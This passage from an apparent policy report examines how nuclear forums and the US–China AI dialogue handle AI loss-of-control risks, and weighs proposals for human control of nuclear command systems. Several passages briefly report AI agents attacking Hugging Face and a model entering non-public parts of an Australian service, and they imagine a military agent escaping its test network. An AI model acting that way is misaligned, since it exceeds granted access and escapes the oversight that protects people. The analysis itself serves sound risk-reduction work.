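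The NPT's membership suits AI even less than its subject does. The treaty gives special status to the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which has nothing to do with who builds advanced AI today. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would have the same standing in an NPT discussion as the United States and China, which have the leading developers. India and Israel, which both have large technology industries, would be absent. Nobody expects the treaty to be amended for AI, since that would take the support of most members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board.

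The treaty's subject is a good explanation for the absence of loss of control over AI in general. It doesn't explain why the conference also failed to agree on AI in nuclear command, where the link to the treaty is obvious.

### Companies that are not at the table

Governments own nuclear weapons and employ the people who operate them, so a president can promise human control and then give orders to ensure it. But private companies build most advanced AI, and a diplomat in the P5 process cannot promise how a company will run its models unless the diplomat's government has the legal power to tell the company what to do.

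The companies could be invited, however. On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). All of the P5 sit on the Council, so they have already heard from the companies. On 24 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and other technology executives attended the White House dinner for Xi Jinping.

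Treaties can also apply to companies that take no part in the talks. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors check nuclear material at privately owned reactors, because the safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activity in countries without nuclear weapons. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. In both cases, governments made the commitment and then passed laws binding their own industries.

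Governments have been slower to do this for AI, partly because they want their companies to win. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a tool of global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action" together. Companies face the same pressure. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead.

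An agreement between governments is the obvious remedy for that fear, since no company would then have to slow down alone. OpenAI itself had just called on governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns. The role of private companies therefore complicates international talks but also gives governments more reason to hold them.

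### The power of one state to block a text

Do Hung Viet deleted the human control paragraph from the draft NPT document in May 2026 after Russia reportedly opposed it. The consensus rule, which lets a single state block text, can explain that deletion. It explains the absence of wider AI risks much less well, because none of the drafts mentioned them.

Delegations may have kept quiet about the wider risks because they expected an objection. But Mexico confined its General Assembly resolution to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even though it needed only a majority there. Removing the veto was therefore not enough to bring the wider problem onto the agenda. Mexico's choice doesn't prove that other governments lacked interest in that problem, because Mexico was keeping its resolution modest to win over nuclear-armed states.

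The number of subjects in an NPT document may be a greater obstacle to agreement than the number of states. One text covers test bans, power plants, inspections and regional disputes, and in 2026 the members adopted none of it because the United States and Iran could not agree on one paragraph. Any agreement between the United States and China also needs the consent of both, but at their September 2026 summit they could publish whatever they had settled and leave out the rest. They announced an AI channel despite their continuing dispute over Taiwan.

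### No agreed test for "out of control"

The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control under some experts' definitions but not others. If a treaty required governments to report every loss of control, the United States might or might not have to report that attack, depending on the definition used.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and compare the result with a plant's records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI system is under control, and a system that behaves well during testing may behave differently later.

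Yet states have often agreed on rules before defining the terms. The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon", and the Lima sentence does not define its terms either. Without a definition, a rule on AI loss of control would be hard to inspect or enforce, but governments could still make a political statement that they will keep advanced AI under human control. Xi has already used such language on his own. In his opening remarks in Washington in September, he called for ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to ABC News.

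### The refusal of UN authority

The United States has stated this obstacle most clearly. In November 2025, it voted in the First Committee against a resolution on military AI in general. The General Assembly later adopted the resolution as 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

In its explanation of vote, the American delegation said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution "risks starting down" the path to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American "warfighters". It added that letting the UN settle how AI develops would stifle innovation and amount to a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

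The American argument is mostly about what might come later. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the delegation's wording, "risks starting down", implies that this one did not set up such a regime. A government can reasonably worry that discussions will lead to norms and norms to demands, as Mexico's use of the Lima sentence in resolution 80/23 recently showed. But the same worry would be a reason to refuse to discuss almost anything at the UN. On the same occasion, the United States joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information and communications technologies, while insisting that the UN must not take on an operational role there.

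The delegation also said that the United States welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". That could include several nuclear forums. The P5 process is not a UN body, and the NPT's review conferences are meetings of the treaty's members, although UN staff provide the secretariat. American hostility to UN control of AI therefore cannot by itself explain why the P5 states have published nothing on AI loss of control.

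Not all the major powers oppose a UN role. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September 2026 that China valued the UN's central role and wanted a fair global system for governing AI, according to a Japanese-language Xinhua report (2026). Russia wanted to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, where it could block any result. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose resolution 80/58.

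China's support for the UN also has limits. It abstained when the Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to explain how they keep NC3 under human control. A UN system for AI in general would restrain American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, whereas answering questions about nuclear command would expose one of the most secret parts of the Chinese state. The two positions are consistent if China prefers UN governance where it burdens China least.

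The United States alone can do a great deal to keep wider AI control risks out of UN forums, because it is home to several of the leading AI companies. A rule it rejected would not cover many of the systems that other governments worry about most.

### The gap on the civilian side

The UN has done more on AI outside the disarmament bodies, but it has limited its work there too. The American-led Assembly resolution of March 2024, one of the texts the Lima readouts refer to, covers AI systems only "in the non-military domain". The Assembly set the same limit in 2025 when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

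This limit made it easier for governments to accept the civilian work, since none of them had to discuss their weapons. It also means that the panel could assess the attack by OpenAI's agents, which involved a company's systems, but would exceed its mandate by studying the same behaviour in an army's planning software. The risk of losing control may be much the same in both cases, because armed forces can adapt commercial models.

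Suppose a military AI agent escaped its test network and began interfering with another country's warning radars. The civilian panel could not take up the case as a military matter. The First Committee could discuss it, but the United States objects to UN work on military AI, and nuclear-armed states object to questions about NC3. An NPT conference could discuss the nuclear danger but probably not how the agent escaped.

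Moving the wider AI control risks from disarmament bodies to civilian ones would not guarantee broad agreement, because UN members are divided on civilian AI. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, split 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, in a vote on AI. A year earlier, resolution 80/58 on military AI had received more than twice as many votes in favour.

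### The US–Chinese dialogue on "super intelligence"

Until September 2026, no agreement between the leading AI powers appeared to cover the wider AI control risks. Before that month's summit, Asia Society called the Lima statement "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

The successor to the Geneva talks grew out of trade negotiations. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead an American delegation to AI talks before Xi's visit. The talks took place in September, and on the 24th China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was counting only talks under the trade mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva in 2024.

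After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the American and Chinese governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American wording below is from a White House fact sheet quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

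| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities. If the American text used the word in that sense, the agreement might not cover any system that exists today. But President Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably have the same scope.

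The two September passages match closely in substance, as the two accounts of Lima did. The Lima sentence only states a principle about nuclear weapons, while the September text sets up mechanisms but contains no principle about how either country should control its AI. Neither September passage mentions nuclear weapons, and the Chinese list of eight outcomes does not repeat the Lima sentence.

The AI agreement is seventh on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The ministry says separately that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The governments thus put AI incidents and military crises under separate arrangements and did not say which would apply to an incident involving a military AI system.

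### Which ministries lead

The Treasury leads on the American side. Bessent ran the preparatory talks, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he focused on creating the incident channel.

China has not clearly named a lead ministry. The foreign ministry published the agreement, but the commerce ministry had reported the first session and promised follow-up under the trade mechanism. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the "competent authorities", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her answer suggests the foreign ministry was not running the dialogue.

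This is a marked change from the 2024 Geneva talks, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Economic officials on both sides may understand one another better. Bessent also sees Trump and Xi's trade dealings up close, so the dialogue has a direct route to both leaders that a meeting of technical experts might lack.

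Economic officials, however, do not run nuclear forces or test AI models. Combining AI safety with trade also makes it easier for either government to use one issue as leverage on the other. In November, days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. An AI dialogue within the trade talks gives China an even better opportunity to bring up export controls than it had in Geneva.

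### What counts as an incident

Neither government has given a definition. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet contains none, and the Chinese list has none either. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each country would give the other.

According to Stan, the United States proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that count as national security threats. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent later spoke of either government swiftly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

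Those two descriptions could lead to different results. The attack on Hugging Face was plainly a serious incident involving American models, but the United States might have decided that it did not threaten China's security and not reported it. In June an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and Australia would not have learned anything about it through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

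Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power grid, for example, American officials would have to decide quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered it, and a prompt warning from Beijing would help only if they believed it.

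The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better comparison for the channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which some commentators have used. The agreement, signed that September, required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, if they created the same risk. The country whose weapon was involved had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless.

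The 1971 agreement thus specified when officials should call and what they should do next. The published passages on the AI channel specify neither. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Governments may keep some details secret, but the officials who receive an alert need to know them.

Even if governments define an incident well, they also have a reason not to use the channel, because sending an alert means admitting a failure and may reveal what a country's best models can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust might hinder this.

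### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both subjects are much closer to AI loss of control than anything in the nuclear forums, but China's list of outcomes mentions neither.

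A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the talks. The two presidents met on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention a session of the dialogue or an agreement on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

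It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The closest thing to a result is a remark Bessent made on his return. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him telling CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

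If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding goes beyond Lima in one way, by covering conventional as well as nuclear operations. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who merely passed on a machine's order would be involved. The word "major" also leaves each country to decide which operations are covered, although a nuclear strike would certainly be one.

The evidence for it is also weaker than for the Lima sentence, which both governments published. This time an American official described an agreement in a television interview, and the Chinese account contains only Xi's more general call for human control of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

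The understanding limits what a government may let its own military AI do. It does not cover what should happen if a company's model starts acting outside anyone's control, which seems to be the danger the incident channel is designed for. Even in a dialogue about advanced AI in general, the only reported agreement on substance was a promise about military decisions.

Diplomacy between the United States and China does cover the wider AI control risks, but only through an agenda item and an undefined communication channel. How far this develops depends heavily on the two leaders, who were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The American government has already set a limit. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global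 governance".

### A research centre with money from all five

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which relies mainly on voluntary contributions, set up a centre on AI, peace and security in 2026. According to its head, all five nuclear-weapon states fund it.

That is surprising for a group that could not keep one paragraph on AI in the NPT text, and especially for the United States, which rejects UN control over AI. The most likely explanation is that governments object to research much less than to rules. A research centre can organise meetings, compare national policies and suggest definitions, but it cannot vote on a text or ask a government to account for its nuclear command system. Funding also keeps a government informed about the research and in contact with the researchers.

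The centre could help with definitions, since experts from all five countries could work on terms such as "incident" without committing their governments. But the funding does not show that the five governments would accept the results, because they have long paid for disarmament work while keeping their weapons.

### Whether nuclear forums were the right place

Supporters of using nuclear forums can point out that rival governments have few other places where they regularly discuss how to avoid an accidental catastrophe. Nuclear diplomats have decades of experience with hotlines, notifications and inspections, which might all be useful for AI. Nuclear war is also one of the worst things a runaway AI system could cause. And a narrow nuclear promise might lead to broader talks, as Sullivan hoped the Lima sentence would.

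Countries without nuclear weapons or leading AI companies have a further reason to favour a treaty conference. They can take part in one, whereas the US–Chinese dialogue excludes them. An AI system that escaped human control would not stay within American and Chinese borders, as the breach of the Australian service suggests on a small scale.

One argument against raising wider AI control risks in nuclear forums is that AI models change too quickly for the NPT's meeting schedule. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack about three months after the 2026 NPT conference ended, and the next preparatory meeting is not until 2028. By contrast, the United States and China had scheduled a second exchange within about two months of the first.

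Discussing wider AI control risks in nuclear forums would also tie them to disputes that have little to do with AI, such as those over disarmament and no first use. A proposal on AI loss of control would become one more item for states to trade or block, and could make it even harder for NPT members to agree on a final document.

On balance, the critics are right that the general problem of AI loss of control does not belong in nuclear forums. The NPT was not designed to bring together the states that matter most on this issue, the companies that build the systems or the experts who test them. Leaving the subject out of an NPT document is therefore no great loss in itself.

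They are less convincing where the two problems overlap. Suppose a company's agent got into the early-warning network and began altering its data. American officials might classify this as an AI incident and send an alert through the US–Chinese channel that the Treasury negotiated, while military officers had perhaps ten minutes to tell the president whether missiles were on their way. If the agent had disrupted Russian warning systems, that channel would not directly help, because Russia is not part of it. Nuclear forums are well suited to planning for such a case, and the 1971 agreement shows that nuclear rivals can write rules for interference with warning systems.

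## Proposals to define, check and extend the commitment

The 1971 agreement had no inspectors, but a nuclear accident is hard to hide. A government could break its promise of human control just by changing software, however, and its rivals might not notice. This makes the commitment hard to check and complicates almost every proposal to extend it.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Missiles are much easier to monitor than software. Kimball says Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and China has about 550, including empty silos, and argues that governments could check a freeze at those numbers largely from a distance. Nobody can count software this way, because the same computers in a bunker could run a program that displays radar tracks or one that sends launch orders, and an engineer could replace one program with the other overnight.

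Older treaties relied on inspections and on telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that both are becoming less effective for newer technologies such as AI in command systems. The United States and Russia lost even the older kind of binding transparency when New START expired on 5 February 2026.

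An inspector inside the command system would see more, but could also gather intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Daley is writing about limits on AI training, which takes place in large data centres with visible power supplies. The problem is probably worse for NC3, because a model that classifies radar tracks might need only a few machines in an existing building, and an inspector who traced its connections would learn which cables an attacker would need to cut.

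Disagreement over inspections has limited arms control agreements before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Inspectors with full access in peacetime might still miss a breach, because an automatic launch system can sit idle for years while officers do their normal jobs. A government might not even know that it had broken one of the wider promises. If officers gradually stopped questioning their software, the rules and equipment would look the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of nuclear weapons.

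The lack of checks matters most for warning and planning software, where a government that fears falling behind has a reason to cheat.

### Joint statements and national policies

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". A joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states would be the least demanding step, but it would not create those safeguards by itself. Su and colleagues think the five already treat human control as an implicit norm and should confirm it explicitly. They would like the other nuclear-armed states to do the same, and possibly also allies whom a nuclear power might consult before using its weapons.

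A statement about the decision alone would not cover the warning and advice that come before it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) therefore proposes that the P5 process develop a common agenda that also covers AI-generated assessments in warning systems and communication about incidents. Either the statement or the agenda would need Russia's consent, and Russia reportedly opposed similar wording at the NPT conference. Kimball would prefer a binding agreement, which would make the commitment harder for a new government to drop but would not make violations easier to detect.

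Published national policies could be more detailed. Besides the call in resolution 80/23, Su and colleagues propose national declarations on how each state is integrating AI, perhaps reinforced by the UN Security Council. Kimball wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of experts and to accept independent audits.

Such documents can contain very little. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, Britain's defence ministry replied that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks was under way. A useful policy would answer specific questions, such as whether software may discard a radar track before an officer sees it. Outsiders would still have to trust the government's answers, but a leak could show that a specific answer was false, which is almost impossible with a vague one.

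### Functions closed to AI

Some proposals would keep AI out of particular tasks. In his July 2026 speech, Kimball suggested that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. He also opposed using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a nuclear war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative advises against using AI for automated retaliation and considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky.

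Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They think it might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state could otherwise avoid the ban by calling its system conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear weapon is in service yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. Russia would still have to agree on what the ban meant for Poseidon, its nuclear torpedo.

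A list of NC3 functions closed to AI would be harder to write because governments define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition covers everything from awareness of a threat to planning, deciding and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems. The two governments could therefore sign the same list and apply it to different equipment.

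Functions closed to AI also depend on functions open to it. Suppose officers had to choose nuclear targets without AI but chose them from satellite images that AI had already sorted. They would be following the rule, but any missile launcher the software had failed to detect would be missing from their target list.

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are preparing a fuller list of possible limits. The European Leadership Network's project description, *Firebreaks*, calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot", partly because nuclear operations are opaque. The partners plan to test their ideas in exercises based on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the ideas would work there. Starting with the United States makes sense because it publishes the most, but the resulting limits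 may fit other countries poorly.

### Reviews and shared tests

In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews with AI in mind. It argues that older reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave largely as designed.

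The European Leadership Network proposes that reviewers check whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it remains clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It wants governments to repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

Having governments review their own systems is probably the most practical of the proposals, because each can do so without waiting for a rival and benefits even if no other government does the same. But because reviewers look for faults, they might not object to software that works as intended and leaves an officer ten seconds to approve its advice. The findings would also stay secret, so other governments would learn little more than that a review had taken place.

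Governments could learn more from exchanges on testing standards. Su and colleagues suggest common standards for safety and performance when states integrate AI into nuclear systems. For example, governments could compare how many simulated false alarms a warning system must reject before it enters service. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that such agreements would be easier because much of the technology is commercial, so its testing practices are already partly public. This argument is more convincing for a language model adapted from a company's product than for software built to read one country's radars.

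A shared standard would not prove that a state applied it. An opponent might also learn from detailed test results how to fool the system, so governments would probably exchange methods but keep the results secret. Daley offers an encouraging precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. However, its work took two decades, and AI will change in that time.

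### Decision time and interference

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which came out of a July meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts, calls on states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. The European Leadership Network supports de-alerting, or changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch.

If Russia attacked, an American president would have roughly ten minutes between the start of the briefing and the last chance to launch the silo-based missiles. A fixed minimum decision time longer than that would amount to a ban on launching them before the Russian warheads landed.

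Many supporters want a waiting period because it would rule out launching on warning or under attack, and military planners would resist it for the same reason. Su and colleagues find that states with plans for such launches appear to be holding on to them more firmly. A leader could also ignore a waiting period in a crisis unless the delay was physical. Storing warheads away from their missiles would slow a launch in this way, and inspectors could check it. But extra time helps only if leaders can use it to get better evidence, which they can't do if all their information comes from the same faulty model.

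Some proposals would protect a state's NC3 from outside interference. The Stockholm Initiative wants states to refrain from interfering with another state's NC3, Pakistan wants a ban on using AI to do so, and the Rome Declaration calls for preventing cyber operations against NC3. American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards for military AI in September 2026. According to *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026), one danger behind the proposal is that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other was involved.

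The victim of an attack might find evidence on its own networks, which makes this ban easier to check than most other proposals. But the evidence could be ambiguous. Su and colleagues summarise an earlier dialogue in which Chinese and American experts noted that an intruder might only be spying, that an attack on a shared network might not be aimed at nuclear forces, and that a third party might be trying to provoke a conflict.

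A ban among nuclear-armed states would also leave out countries such as Ukraine, whose drones have damaged Russian warning radars. Su and colleagues think Japan may also seek ways to disrupt an opponent's NC3. No ban on interference would prevent a false alarm caused by a country's own software.

### A rule for warnings

The European Leadership Network proposes, as minimum conditions, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions come close to a possible agreement among nuclear-armed states that no warning of an attack may reach a leader on AI output alone.

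The rule's effect depends heavily on how "alone" is interpreted. If an officer only had to read the AI's alert and forward it, the rule would change almost nothing, especially if the officer was prone to automation bias. A stronger version would require an officer to examine a second kind of evidence that had not passed through the same model.

A model that monitors infrared satellite data for missile launches might compare a suspicious heat source with records of earlier launches, a use that *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes. The model could make an error like the one the Irregular Warfare Center recounts from 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile. Under the stronger rule, officers would hold back the model's alert until a radar, read through separate software, also showed missiles. If the radar showed nothing when missiles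 should have been in view, they would treat the alert as a probable fault.

The rule could greatly reduce the number of false warnings that reach the leader. If the satellite software raised one false alarm a year and the radar check wrongly confirmed one in a hundred, a false warning would reach the leader about once a century. This works only if the two systems fail for different reasons. A tool such as Pathfinder, which merges data from hundreds of sensors, could undermine the rule if the same model processed both the satellite and the radar readings.

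The rule would also delay warnings, because radars detect missiles later than satellites do. An attacker might destroy the radars first, so the rule would need an exception that let officers pass on a warning clearly labeled as unconfirmed. A government could abuse that exception, but without it a leader might get no warning of a real attack. The rule would not cover the opposite error, in which the software discards a real launch and no warning reaches the leader. Officers could reduce that risk by checking a random sample of the discarded tracks.

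A state could offer several kinds of evidence that it followed the rule without handing over its software.

| Evidence | What it would support | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A published procedure | Officers have orders to seek a second source | Very little |
| An exercise with foreign observers and invented data | Officers hold back an AI alert that the radar does not confirm | Some staffing and timing |
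| Sealed records of past alerts | Officers recorded a second source at the time | How often alerts occur |
| An audit by the state's own cleared experts | The real system matches the published procedure | Little, if only the conclusion is public |

An exercise with foreign observers would have a precedent. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm.

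Sealed records would rely on a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. After an alert, officers would record the time, the types of sensor that gave matching readings and the name of the person who checked them. The state would give its rival only the fingerprint. Years later, the rival could ask to see a few records and compare them with their fingerprints. To hide how often alerts occurred, the state could send one fingerprint every day, whether or not there had been an alert.

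Daley calls this kind of separation between proof of compliance and the secrets around it "filterability", and says that whether it would work against a rival state in monitoring AI training remains conjecture. It would have a further weakness in NC3, because a matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since the fingerprint was made, but not that the record was true when an officer wrote it.

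This evidence could show that officers know the rule and practise it, which is much more than the Lima sentence offers. But none of it could show what a government would do in a real crisis, when it could switch to other software.

### First step or limit

Many critics of the human control commitment support the principle but doubt that it will lead to anything wider. Its defenders see it as a starting point. A War on the Rocks article supporting a joint declaration calls such a text a "building block", because states could accept it without giving up any capabilities and revise it as the technology changed.

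Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear subjects. In response to the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, it argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would deal with capabilities that remain in flux for years rather than months.

The defenders' best evidence is that the idea has spread from three governments in 2022 to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The American and Chinese experts who proposed safeguards in September 2026 built on the Lima principle, and the understanding that Bessent described in November would extend that principle to conventional operations. But it is unclear whether any of these steps caused the next.

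Critics reply that governments have promised only what was easy. Perry World House itself says governments found the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fixation on this danger has led people to neglect more realistic ones. Another War on the Rocks article, on the Lima statement, warns that it is "too early to take a victory lap", because keeping AI from taking over nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. Su and colleagues quote experts who think promises without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

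The critics' best evidence comes from events since Lima. By March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command was calling AI "integral" to its mission, and the major nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on putting the commitment into practice. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also cited their existing commitment when explaining why they had not supported resolution 80/23. This is close to what the critics fear, because the three governments could point to a narrow commitment while declining a wider one.

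Still, armed forces had their own reasons to adopt AI, and there is no sign that any government dropped a stricter plan because of the Lima statement. The commitment has not kept AI out of the rest of NC3, but the record does not show that the commitment helped AI spread there.

So far the commitment has grown mainly in ways that require nuclear-armed states to give up little. The United States and China are not known to have agreed on any rule for the software that warns or advises their leaders. If they accepted even a modest rule, such as a requirement to tell leaders which assessments come from AI, defenders of the commitment would have much better evidence that a narrow promise can lead to a wider one.
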